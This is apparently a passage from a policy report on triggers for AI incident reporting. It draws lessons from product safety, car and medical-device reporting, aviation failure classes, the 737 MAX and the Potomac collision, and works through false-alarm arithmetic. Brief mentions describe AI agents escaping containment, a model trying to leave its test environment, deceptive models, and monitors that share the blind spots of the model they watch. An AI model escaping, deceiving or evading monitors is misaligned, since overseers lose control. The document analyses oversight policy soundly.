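To find the level of risk, an assessor describes step by step how the product could hurt somebody, judges how bad the injury would be, and estimates how likely the whole sequence is. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) sets out this procedure. Severity has four levels, which the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *EU Injury Severity Rating Table* reproduces. They depend largely on the medical treatment needed and on whether the damage is permanent. The Commission's 2019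 guidelines for Safety Gate combine severity and probability in a matrix:

| Chance of the injury over the product's life | First aid is enough | May need emergency care | Hospital stay or lasting damage | Death or severe disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 2 | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 2 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
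| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The Tread+ makes a good test case. Peloton had more than 150 reports for about 125,000 treadmills, or roughly one for every 830 machines, within two and a half years. A treadmill lasts longer than that and many owners never report an incident, so suppose that one machine in 200 pulls something under during its life. Suppose also that in one case in five the victim is a small child, and that one such child in 20 dies or suffers a comparable injury. Then

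1/200 × 1/5 × 1/20 = 1/20,000

which the matrix rates as a high risk in the column for death. If one child in four would die or be disabled, the result is 1 in 4,000 and the risk is serious. An assessor could have made a rough version of this estimate in 2019, before anybody had died.

A simple count of deaths would have given a lower rating, even afterwards. One death among 125,000 machines falls between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000, which makes it a medium risk. The scenario method rates the risk higher because it uses the non-fatal entrapments as evidence about fatal ones.

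This example also shows the method's weakness, because the rating changed from high to serious on the basis of a guess about how often a trapped child would die, for which there was hardly any data. The Commission's guidelines advise assessors to try other plausible values and see whether the rating changes, which at least shows which guess affects the rating most.

### Cars and the TREAD Act

American carmakers have long had to report a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of determining that it exists. They must report even if no one has been injured, but a company can take years to determine that a defect exists.

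In August 2000, the tyre maker Firestone recalled millions of tyres whose treads could peel off at speed. Many were on Ford Explorers, which often rolled over when a tyre failed. NHTSA eventually received reports of 271 deaths. An insurance researcher had sent the agency 21 cases in 1998. Ford had begun replacing tyres on vehicles in Saudi Arabia in 1999, but American law didn't require it to report the replacements.

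Congress passed the TREAD Act within three months of the recall. Under the resulting rules (49 CFR Part 579), larger carmakers must send NHTSA quarterly figures on deaths, injuries, property damage, consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports (accounts of faults from dealers and company staff). Most of these figures are broken down by model and by part of the vehicle. Carmakers must also report safety recalls abroad. A company has to send the figures whether or not it believes anything is wrong, so it can't delay them by putting off a decision about a defect.

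The reports began in 2003, but they didn't prevent the next disaster, which involved a faulty ignition switch in General Motors cars. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the key out of the "run" position. The engine then stopped, the steering became heavy, and the air bags wouldn't inflate in a crash. GM recalled about 2.6 million cars over the switch in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

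NHTSA had received usable warnings years earlier. After a crash in 2006 killed two teenagers in Wisconsin, a state trooper wrote that the ignition had apparently moved out of "run" and that the air bags hadn't inflated. The agency had his report in 2007. That autumn, one of its officials proposed investigating air bag failures in these cars, based on 29 complaints, four fatal crashes and 14 field reports, but a panel decided against it. Staff looked at the question again in 2010 and found no rising trend.

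The Transportation Department's inspector general examined the failure in an audit published in June 2015. The audit found problems at each stage after the data arrived:

- The carmakers' reports used 24 broad categories, and NHTSA gave little guidance on which one to choose. A single bad switch could therefore appear as trouble with the engine, the electrical system or the air bags.
- NHTSA did little to check whether the companies' data were complete and accurate.
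- Its statisticians had no baseline for what the numbers would look like without a defect, so they couldn't tell a warning from chance.
- One employee did the first screening of consumer complaints, which arrived by the hundred each day.
- Staff had no agreed standard for how much evidence justified an investigation.

The audit also found that staff didn't realise that moving the switch could disable the air bags, so they looked for separate explanations.

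The TREAD Act specified what a company must send and when, but it didn't require NHTSA to act on any pattern in the data. A second trigger could have filled that gap, such as a rule requiring NHTSA engineers to examine any model whose air bags fail at twice the normal rate for two quarters in a row, and to record their reasons if they decide not to investigate. Such a rule would have given the 2007 panel a standard to apply and required someone to calculate the normal rate, though it might not have led to an earlier recall.

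Better analysis might still have failed because GM withheld what it knew. Its engineers had approved the switch even though it turned too easily, and in 2005 the company told dealers to advise owners to take heavy items off their key rings. GM later improved the switch but kept the old part number, which made the change hard to detect. Federal prosecutors charged GM with concealing the defect, and it paid $900 million in 2015 to settle the case. GM's concealment is only part of the explanation, since the inspector general found that NHTSA also overlooked evidence it had.

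### Malfunctions and trends in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires medical device manufacturers to report near misses as well as injuries. Under Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a manufacturer has 30 days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It has the same 30 days to report a malfunction that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. The deadline is five working days when the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

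Suppose a ventilator stops while a nurse is beside it, and she restarts it before the patient is harmed. The same failure at night, with nobody in the room, would probably kill the patient. The manufacturer must report the failure even though the patient was unharmed, because this test depends on what would happen if the failure recurred.

"Likely" sets a higher threshold for reporting than the "could" of consumer law, and a company might use it to dismiss a fault as improbable. The FDA limits this by presuming that a malfunction that has caused a death or serious injury is likely to do so again. The presumption normally ends after two years without another such case. Until then, companies must report further malfunctions of the same kind even if no one is hurt. A first report does not require past harm.

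Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices, but not malfunctions. If a nurse tells nobody about a malfunctioning ventilator, the manufacturer never learns about it. The FDA also receives more than two million device reports a year, so, like NHTSA, it has difficulty finding the important ones.

The EU's Regulation 2017/745 on medical devices defines a serious incident as one that "led, might have led or might lead" to death or another listed harm. The EU's AI Act, passed seven years later, requires reports of incidents that lead to such harm but omits "might have led" and "might lead". European legislators therefore already had wording that covered near misses.

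Under Article 88 of the device regulation, a manufacturer must also report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of minor incidents or expected side effects if the increase could seriously alter the balance between the device's benefits and risks and may make those risks unacceptable. The manufacturer compares the new figures with the frequency it had predicted for the device.

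For example, a company might expect 20 false alarms a month from all its infusion pumps. If the alarms are independent, the standard deviation is the square root of 20, or about 4.5. A common rule is to react when a count is more than three standard deviations above the expected one:

20 + 3 × 4.5 = 33.5

The company would then investigate when false alarms reached 34 in a month. If nothing were wrong, a month that bad would occur by chance only about once in 370 months. The company can notice the change before it understands the cause, even if no single alarm is dangerous.

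The regulation lets the manufacturer choose its own method and observation period rather than prescribing this test, but both must be written into its surveillance plan in advance. That prevents the manufacturer from choosing a convenient method after seeing the results, but it could still make an inflated prediction, such as 40 alarms a month, and never exceed its own threshold. The main protection against inflated predictions is that authorities can make their own assessment.

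### What would work for AI

The wording of section 15(b) would need few changes for AI. A law could require developers to report information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a model, or the security around it, has a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury. Developers would then have to report weaknesses that allow theft or escape even if no injury had occurred, whereas SB 53 requires an injury. The FDA's malfunction test would suit events such as the Hugging Face break-in. Officials would ask what would probably happen if a group of agents got out again, perhaps into a hospital's network, and would give less weight to the fact that a software company stopped them the first time. CPSC's rule on what a company should have known would also work well for AI, since developers keep detailed logs.

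A wider reporting duty could still end as the TREAD Act's did. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives under SB 53, but the Act does not specify any finding that would require it to investigate. The office would need a second trigger, for investigations, and staff able to understand the reports.

The concept of a defect poorly suits products that, like the knife, are dangerous because they work as intended. GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in a browser, and this ability makes it both dangerous and useful to defenders. Section 15(b) also covers unreasonable risks without a defect, but the company must weigh the product's usefulness against the possible harm, which is hard for a general-purpose model with thousands of uses. A capability threshold is a better trigger for this kind of danger.

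Safety Gate's risk calculation depends on knowing how people use a product. A treadmill has one main purpose, and an assessor can describe the few steps by which it might trap a child. Nobody can list every way people will use a general-purpose model, and an attacker will look for uses the assessor missed. The data on harm from AI are also much weaker. CPSC collects injury data from a sample of about 100 hospital emergency departments, but hospitals seldom know when a model contributed to an injury. Changing one guess by a factor of five raised the treadmill's rating by a level, and estimates of the chance of an AI-assisted attack can differ by a factor of 1,000.

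Trend reporting needs many similar units. In one respect, an AI model has more of them than any treadmill, because millions of people use copies of the same weights and the developer can record every conversation. A sudden rise in bad medical advice or in attempts to evade monitoring should therefore be fairly easy to detect. But developers replace their models every few months, and a new model's predicted failure rate is partly a guess. The expected number of cases in which a model helps with a biological weapon is close to zero, so a statistical test has no cases to analyze until the first one occurs.

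Consumer products also usually injure people one household at a time, so a regulator that misses the first few injuries can often prevent the rest. Peloton reported long after it should have, but the recall could still protect most Tread+ owners. But one engineered pathogen could kill thousands of people before anybody identified its source. For that kind of harm, even a report of the first malfunction may come too late, so developers need to find the danger in tests before release. Withdrawing a model can be faster than recalling a product, though, because a company that runs the model on its own servers can cut off every user at once, whereas a treadmill maker has to persuade each owner to send the machine back.

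## Thresholds in aviation safety

Before an aircraft carries its first passenger, the manufacturer must work out how severe each possible failure would be, whereas product law mostly acts after a sale. The more severe the failure, the more evidence the manufacturer needs that it will almost never happen. Once the aircraft is in service, other rules require reports of fires, engine failures and near collisions even if nobody is hurt.

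### How rare a failure has to be

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs in the United States. Its main rule on the systems of large passenger aircraft is 14 CFR 25.1309, which it amended in August 2024 through a final rule (Federal Register, 2024). The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains one accepted way to comply. The circular grades failure conditions, such as the loss of all hydraulic power. A failure condition is the effect that one or more failures would have on the aircraft and the people in it.

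| Class | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | How often that is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | 10⁻³ | Once or more in the life of each aircraft |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | Several times across many aircraft |
| Hazardous | An overloaded crew, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | A few times in the life of the whole fleet |
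| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | Never, as far as anyone expects |

The limits are orders of magnitude, so the FAA may accept a catastrophic failure condition at three times the stated figure.

"Multiple" deaths means two or more. A failure that would kill two people needs the same proof as one that would kill 300, so aviation's highest class begins far below the 50 casualties in SB 53. The scale also includes probability, which SB 53 leaves out. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Equipment, systems, and installations*, the equivalent rule for small aeroplanes, requires a "logical and acceptable inverse relationship" between the probability of a failure condition and its severity. In the table, the allowed probability falls by a factor of 100 with each step up in severity from minor.

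The limit of 10⁻⁹ has a known derivation. Engineers started from the accident record of earlier airliners, which had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those accidents. The engineers then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could destroy it, and divided the risk equally among them:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

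The assumption of 100 was a convenient guess, and a modern aircraft may have more. But anyone who disputes the limit can see which step to challenge, whereas California's legislature left no calculation to explain its figure of 50.

With rare exceptions, an aircraft design won't be approved if any single failure could be catastrophic, however improbable that failure is. If one valve's failure could bring down the aircraft, the manufacturer has to add a second valve or limit what happens when the first one fails, even if it calculates that the valve will fail only once in ten billion hours. The FAA also wants probability estimates to supplement engineering judgement, not replace it, because estimates of such small probabilities depend on many assumptions, and a mistake in any of them could make the estimate far too low.

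### One system across a fleet

Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 25 years. The fleet flies

1,000 × 3,000 × 25 = 75 million hours

A failure condition at the limit for its class would then occur this often:

| Class | Expected occurrences over the fleet's life |
|---|---|
| Major | 750 |
| Hazardous | 7.5 |
| Catastrophic | 0.075 |

The catastrophic failure has about a 7 percent chance of happening at least once, so even a design that meets the standard carries some risk. If the aircraft had 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, the fleet would lose an aircraft about every three years. Manufacturers therefore need to keep most of these conditions well below the limit.

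Now suppose the aircraft needs a working flight-control computer to stay in the air, and such a computer fails once in 100,000 hours. One computer would break the single-failure rule and would also be 10,000 times too unreliable. With a second, independent computer, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

which is within the limit. This assumes that somebody would notice if the backup failed. If it can fail silently and mechanics test it only every 1,000 hours, a failed backup will on average have been dead for 500 hours when they find it. The chance that it is dead when the crew needs it is about 500 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.005, and the combined probability rises to

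10⁻⁵ × 0.005 = 5 × 10⁻⁸

That is 50 times the limit. A test every ten hours would reduce it to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The severity class thus sets a maintenance schedule before anyone has been hurt. The 2024 amendment added specific requirements for such hidden failures.

The method depends on the manufacturer correctly predicting, in the first step, what a failure would do. A wrong prediction puts the failure in the wrong class, so every later calculation uses the wrong limit.

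### Events that need no injury

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, defines the basic terms for investigations in Annex 13 to its founding convention. An *accident* involves a death, a serious injury, major damage to the aircraft or its disappearance. A *serious incident* is an event whose circumstances indicate a high probability of an accident. An *incident* is any other event that affects or could affect safety. According to a note in the annex, an accident and a serious incident differ only in the result.

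If two airliners miss each other by 50 feet because one pilot turned in time, the country where it happened must investigate the near miss, just as it would a collision. This duty covers serious incidents to any aircraft heavier than 2,250 kilograms. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, and Gomez and colleagues cite this principle as a precedent for AI.

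Someone must first report an event to the authorities. American rules require this largely through lists of reportable events, while the EU combines a list with a reporting duty on individual workers.

| Rule | Who reports | Examples that need no injury | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 CFR 830.5 | The aircraft's operator, to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | A fire in flight; a failure of the flight controls; a pilot too ill to fly | Immediately |
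| 14 CFR 21.3 | The manufacturer, to the FAA | An engine failure; toxic fumes in the cabin; a defect that could cause either | 24 hours after it determines that the event or defect is reportable |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others, usually to their employer | A near collision; a loss of control | 72 hours |

A list of reportable events saves the person reporting from having to make a difficult judgement. A pilot knows whether the engine caught fire, but the developer of a deceptive AI model has to decide whether the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" under SB 53. The list for American aircraft operators does include a threshold for damage to property other than the aircraft, but it is $25,000, compared with $1 billion for property damage in SB 53.

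As with the five-day rule for carmakers, a slow internal investigation can postpone the manufacturer's deadline.

Under the European regulation, an employer who receives a report has a further 72 hours to pass it to the national authority, and must also analyse the event. If the employer finds an actual or potential risk, it must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days and should normally finish the analysis within three months. The regulation also bars employers from punishing workers for what they report, unless the workers acted wilfully or with serious disregard of an obvious risk.

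### Reports that pilots volunteer

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles Airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same high ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the pilots at TWA.

The FAA responded with a voluntary reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 the FAA brought in NASA, which has no power over pilots. NASA still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), through which pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can report mistakes or hazards. NASA's analysts alert the people concerned to anything urgent, remove names and put reports into a public database.

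The FAA cannot use a report to punish the person who sent it, except for accidents or crimes. If the agency learns of a violation another way, it will still usually waive the penalty for a pilot who reported it within ten days, as long as the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years. A pilot who accidentally enters the wrong airspace therefore has a personal incentive to report it.

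ASRS receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million since 1976. These reports are very useful for learning how something went wrong but poor for measuring how often it happens. A rise in reports about one airport could mean that the airport has become more dangerous, or only that its pilots have started to report. Pilots also can't report an aircraft they never saw. Research cited in the NTSB's study of the Washington collision found that pilots fail to report because of the effort, fear of the consequences, or doubt that anything will change.

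### The 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the plane's nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

The severity classes should have prevented MCAS from relying on a single sensor. If an MCAS failure had been classed as catastrophic, the single-failure rule would have required a second sensor. Boeing had put unwanted activation of MCAS in a lower class because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct it quickly. But the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a 2012 simulator test in which one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing didn't tell the FAA about the test.

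The aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, the day before the crash, and the crew recovered with the help of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. Indonesian investigators later concluded that this flight met Annex 13's definition of a serious incident. But the crew left the most alarming symptoms out of the maintenance log, and the aircraft took off again the next morning.

The FAA responded fairly quickly to the crash. On November 7 it issued a directive on how pilots should respond to the fault, and on December 3 it completed a risk analysis. FlightGlobal reports that the analysis predicted as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if nobody corrected the flaw. Good Morning America puts that life at about 45 years. The MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people,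 and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

The forecast of 15 crashes sounds like an obvious reason to ground the aircraft at once, but most of the 4,800 didn't exist yet. About 350 were in service that winter. If each aircraft flies for 25 years, the FAA's estimate implies roughly this risk for the 97 days between the analysis and the second crash:

15 crashes ÷ (4,800 aircraft × 25 years) = 1 crash per 8,000 aircraft-years

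350 aircraft × 97/365 of a year = 93 aircraft-years

93 ÷ 8,000 ≈ 1.2 percent

This chance was far too high by the FAA's own design standard, though officials who expected a repair within months may have thought it small enough to accept. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, 15 crashes over the fleet's life come to about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, about 40 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

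The estimate was probably also much too low. Peter DeFazio, the House committee's chairman, said at a hearing in December 2019 that the FAA had assumed 99 of every 100 crews would respond correctly within ten seconds. Even Boeing's own test pilot had failed to do so. If the FAA had assumed that ten crews in 100 would fail instead of one, with everything else unchanged, the forecast would have been 150 crashes and the risk over those 97 days about 12 percent.

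The trigger worked, at least after the first crash, since it produced an analysis within five weeks. The analysis was too optimistic, largely because Boeing had withheld the evidence that would have corrected it. The FAA's decision not to ground the aircraft is the hardest part to defend, because even the optimistic forecast described a danger that the agency would never knowingly have certified. But no rule required it to ground an aircraft at any predicted number of crashes. The analysis also doesn't seem to have changed how senior officials saw the accident. In February 2019, more than two months later, the FAA's head of aviation safety described the Lion Air crash to two committee leaders as a "one off" and attributed it to poor pilot performance.

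### The collision near Washington

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls the collision the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001.

The helicopter was on a published route that ran along the river's east bank and under the approach to one of the airport's runways. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter above the bank at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below a landing airliner. The gap was smaller over the water. Pilots were supposed to see each other and keep apart.

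Several organisations had collected evidence of the danger:

| Evidence from the airport's surroundings | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner and helicopter within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| The same, within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |
| Automatic commands to airline pilots to avoid a helicopter | 2021 to 2024 | 78 |
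| Controllers' mandatory reports of close calls with helicopters | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 |
| ASRS reports of close calls with helicopters | 1988 to 2024 | 33 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 |

The airport handled 944,179 airline take-offs and landings in the 39 months covered by the first two rows. About one in 62 brought an airliner within the wider distance of a helicopter, and about one in 11,000 within the narrower distance. In many of the 15,214 encounters within the wider distance, the helicopter's crew had probably seen the airliner and was lawfully keeping clear of it, so the total shouldn't be read as a count of near misses. That explanation is less plausible for the 85 encounters within the narrower distance.

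They were also precursors in the full sense, since they shared a cause with the later collision. Nobody could have used Heinrich's ratio or any other fixed ratio to turn them into a forecast. But the rule of three gives an upper bound. After 85 encounters without a collision, the chance of a collision in each could still have been as high as

3/85 ≈ 3.5 percent

At about 26 such encounters a year, that could mean nearly one collision a year, though the true risk may have been much lower.

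The FAA had an early-warning trigger, a program that scanned radar data and flagged risky encounters for review. It flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, a period that extends past the collision. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. They reviewed each event separately and, as the NTSB found, mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. An encounter in which both crews followed the rules could therefore be judged acceptable even if following them brought the aircraft too close together.

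Another measure was misleading. Airliners carry equipment that commands the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Around Washington it issued 13.9 commands per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, which placed the airport 114th of 257. But the equipment suppresses these commands below about 900 feet, and the helicopter route crossed the approach far below that height, so the rate was low partly because the equipment could not issue commands where the danger was greatest.

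The information was also scattered. The airline that operated the jet couldn't see the radar data on close encounters. The Army took no part in the national data-sharing program, and because it didn't monitor its helicopters' flight data, it didn't know how often they flew too high. On the stretch of the route that included the collision site, 260 of 523 flights in the 13 months to January 2025 exceeded the maximum altitude at some point. Other helicopter operators often didn't know that they had set off warnings in airliners' cockpits, and one changed its procedures as soon as it found out.

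After a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, a group of the airport's controllers asked the FAA to move the helicopter route away from the runway approach. Members of the group don't remember getting a formal answer. In 2022 the group proposed marking "hotspots" on pilots' charts, including the place where the aircraft later collided. The FAA refused because its charting rules reserved hotspots for dangers on the ground. The agency was also supposed to review the route every year, but it couldn't produce a record of any review.

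In this case the trigger for single events worked, but both the analysis and the decision failed. The FAA had no standard for how many close encounters in one place were too many, so no one was obliged to redesign the route, however many occurred. In 2022 it had introduced a procedure for reviewing patterns, but it withdrew the procedure for revision after three months. NHTSA had the same gap when it missed the faulty ignition switch in General Motors cars. The NTSB now wants the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of them, so that outsiders can count them too. That would help with the analysis, but it wouldn't have forced the FAA to answer its controllers.

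Legal protection for people who filed reports had limits too. A rule against punishing employees for a report still leaves managers many less obvious ways to retaliate. Controllers sent hundreds of voluntary reports about the airport and told investigators they felt comfortable doing so, but other FAA staff said they feared retaliation. One safety specialist would speak to the NTSB only after her retirement was final.

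### Where AI differs

The public knows these details because the NTSB is separate from the FAA. The NTSB doesn't regulate aviation, so it has no regulatory decisions of its own to defend, and it listed the FAA's placement of the route first among the causes. It made 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA, which may decline to follow them. However, the FAA failed to provide some of the information the NTSB requested, and the NTSB can use the industry's shared safety data only with the approval of the board that runs the program. AI has no comparable institution. When outside investigators studied the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could limit the period they covered and the questions they asked.

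Aviation's severity classes also depend on licensing. The FAA must approve an aircraft type's design before it can enter airline service, so a manufacturer can't sell the aircraft unless it shows that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough. American law lets the developer of a frontier model decide whether it is safe enough to release. The 737 MAX shows that a licence gives little protection if the applicant hides an unfavourable test, although the licensing process did give investigators a record of what Boeing had claimed.

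The largest difference between aviation and AI is that aircraft engineers can calculate the probability of a rare failure from the failure rates of pumps, valves and computers, which they have measured over millions of hours, and from physics that is the same for every aircraft. Confirming a probability of 10⁻⁹ through flight experience alone would take, by the rule of three, three billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 years for the example fleet. A frontier model has no comparably stable failure rates, and its failures aren't random when an attacker is trying to cause them.

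The calculation for two computers would also fail for AI. It multiplied their failure rates because the computers failed independently, but if a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, both have the same weights and probably the same blind spots. An attack that gets past the first may well get past the second, so two layers that each miss one attack in 100 could together miss far more than one in 10,000.

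Aviation regulators have faced milder forms of this problem. Software doesn't wear out at a measurable rate, so for complex electronic systems the FAA adds what it calls development assurance, a disciplined process for finding errors in the requirements, design and code. The FAA exempts evacuation slides and emergency lighting from the probability rules because an evacuation can happen in too many ways to define the scenarios. For these, it instead requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability. A general-purpose model is much more like an evacuation slide than a hydraulic pump because its uses are open-ended.

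## False alarms and duties that grow with the evidence

An official who learns that a model tried to leave its test environment can't calculate how likely the model is to do harm, so some alarms will be false. The main argument against early-warning triggers is that every false alarm takes somebody's time or money.

### The case for narrow rules

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, makes that case in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. It praises SB 53 for building rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". It prefers disclosure to technical requirements or approval before release because experts haven't agreed on what counts as dangerous behaviour in a model. Companies can then keep experimenting while legislators collect facts.

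Reason Foundation also worries that reporting will become a formality. SB 53 requires large developers to send regular summaries of their risk assessments even when nothing has changed, and the foundation fears a "bureaucratic sludge that buries insights into true risks". This is a fair complaint about reports due on a fixed schedule, but a weaker one about early-warning triggers, which require reports only when a warning sign appears.

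Banking offers an example of over-reporting. American banks must report suspicious transactions, and they can face heavy penalties for missing one but almost none for reporting too many. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group with an interest in lighter rules, surveyed 19 banks about their reporting in 2017. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports. At the typical bank that kept track, law enforcement followed up on 4 percent of its reports. The others could still be useful, since an investigator can find an old report years later. But the economist Előd Takáts has argued that high fines for failing to report can leave the authorities less informed, because banks report everything instead of picking out the serious cases.

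AI developers could react the same way to a vague duty. If a law required companies to report anything that "could" be dangerous, a cautious company might send 500 reports a year and a careless one only five, which would make the cautious company look worse.

A company can also look less in order to report less. Suppose a safety test costs $200,000 and has a 5 percent chance of finding something serious. If such a finding leads to a halt that costs the company $100 million, the expected cost of running the test is

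$200,000 + 0.05 × $100 million = $5.2 million

If the finding leads only to a report that costs $100,000, the expected cost of the test is $205,000. The heavier duty makes the same test about 25 times as expensive, and a company that cares only about its costs will skip the test. Real companies have other reasons to test, such as avoiding lawsuits and protecting their own safety. A duty to test, or the product-safety rule on what a company should have known, would also help, but neither works well if outsiders can't tell how hard the company looked.

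Finally, a low threshold helps an official who wants to punish a company. The June 2026 export controls showed how quickly the US government can take a model away from its users when it doesn't need a specific finding. Even an investigation that finds nothing can punish a company, because the company pays for lawyers and its customers become nervous.

These problems are one reason specialists still disagree about whether incident management should be precautionary or purely reactive. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists the question as contested and says it is difficult to get companies to disclose incidents.

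### When a precaution is worth its cost

A simple rule from decision theory helps to separate the good objections from the bad ones. Suppose that acting costs *C*, that it would avert a loss *L*, and that the loss will happen with probability *p* if nobody acts. Waiting then has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, while acting costs *C* for certain. Acting is cheaper when

p × L > C

or, after dividing both sides by *L*,

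p > C/L

For a possible loss of $1 billion, a $100,000 report is worthwhile if the chance of the loss is above

$100,000 / $1,000,000,000 = 1 in 10,000

A $100 million halt needs a chance above

$100,000,000 / $1,000,000,000 = 1 in 10

A report doesn't usually cost $100,000, but the figure leaves room for lawyers and for the engineers who have to establish what happened. With some equally rough costs for other duties, the rule gives these thresholds:

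| Duty | Assumed cost | Worthwhile if a $1 billion loss is likelier than |
|---|---|---|
| Record the event in a log | $1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Report it | $100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Investigate it | $2 million | 1 in 500 |
| Restrict some uses of the model | $20 million | 1 in 50 |
| Halt the model | $100 million | 1 in 10 |

The rule assumes that the action always works, that money captures everything that matters, that the decision-maker is neutral about risk, and that nobody would learn anything useful by waiting. The assumption that the action works is plainly wrong for reports. A report prevents nothing until somebody reads it and responds. If an action averts the loss only a fraction *e* of the time, the rule becomes

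p > C/(e × L)

If one report in 20 about a real danger leads somebody to prevent the harm, the threshold for reporting rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. If a halt works nine times in ten, the threshold for halting rises only from 1 in 10 to 1 in 9. The threshold for halting is then about 56 times the threshold for reporting, down from 1,000 times but still far higher. A regulator who ignores reports therefore weakens the case for requiring them.

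A single trigger for every duty is therefore too high for the cheap duties or too low for the expensive ones. If a law imposed all its duties once a $1 billion loss had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the expected loss at that point would be $1 million, which is ten times the cost of a report but only a hundredth of the cost of a halt. At the same probability, a report would be worthwhile for any loss above $100 million, and a halt only for losses above $100 billion.

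This makes a single harm figure for planning, reporting and stopping hard to defend. A legislature could soundly keep one figure and require a different probability for each duty. The AEGIS draft and the FRONTIER Act do something like this when they keep SB 53's figures and add the word "imminent" to the test for a stop. But "imminent" mostly describes how soon a harm would come, and a distant harm can be far more probable than a near one.

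The cost of a halt also depends on how long it lasts. If a model earns its developer $50 billion a year, each day offline costs about $137 million in revenue, and 19 days cost $2.6 billion. Not all of that is a loss to society, since some customers will switch to a rival or do the work later. But a 19-day halt could easily cost more than the $1 billion in damage that the bills treat as catastrophic.

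### Why most alarms are false

The rule depends on a probability, which people tend to overestimate after an alarm. Suppose a developer's monitors pick up 100,000 odd events in a year, and one in 1,000 is the start of something serious. An automated test checks every event, catching 90 percent of the serious ones and wrongly flagging 5 percent of the harmless ones.

There are 100 serious events, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 5 percent of the 99,900 harmless events, which is 4,995. The share of alarms that are real is

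90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8 percent

About one alarm in 56 is real. An alarm raises the probability that an event is serious nearly eighteenfold, from 0.1 percent to about 1.8 percent, but harmless events are so common that they still cause almost all the alarms. The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the base rate, the proportion of all events that are serious. If the base rate were one in ten, two out of three alarms from the same test would be real.

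At 1.8 percent, an alarm passes the thresholds for a report and an investigation, even after the correction for reports that nobody acts on. It falls well short of the 10 percent needed for a halt. Now let human investigators examine all 5,085 alarms, and suppose their check is as accurate as the first test and independent of it. They confirm 81 of the 90 real dangers and wrongly confirm about 250 of the others, so the share of confirmed alarms that are real is

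81 / (81 + 250) ≈ 24 percent

That passes the threshold for a halt. With the costs assumed above and a loss of $1 billion from each serious event, the two policies compare as follows:

| | Halt at the first alarm | Investigate, then halt |
|---|---|---|
| Number of halts | 5,085 | 331 |
| Real dangers stopped | 90 | 81 |
| Cost of investigations | None | $10 billion |
| Cost of halts | $509 billion | $33 billion |
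| Losses averted | $90 billion | $81 billion |

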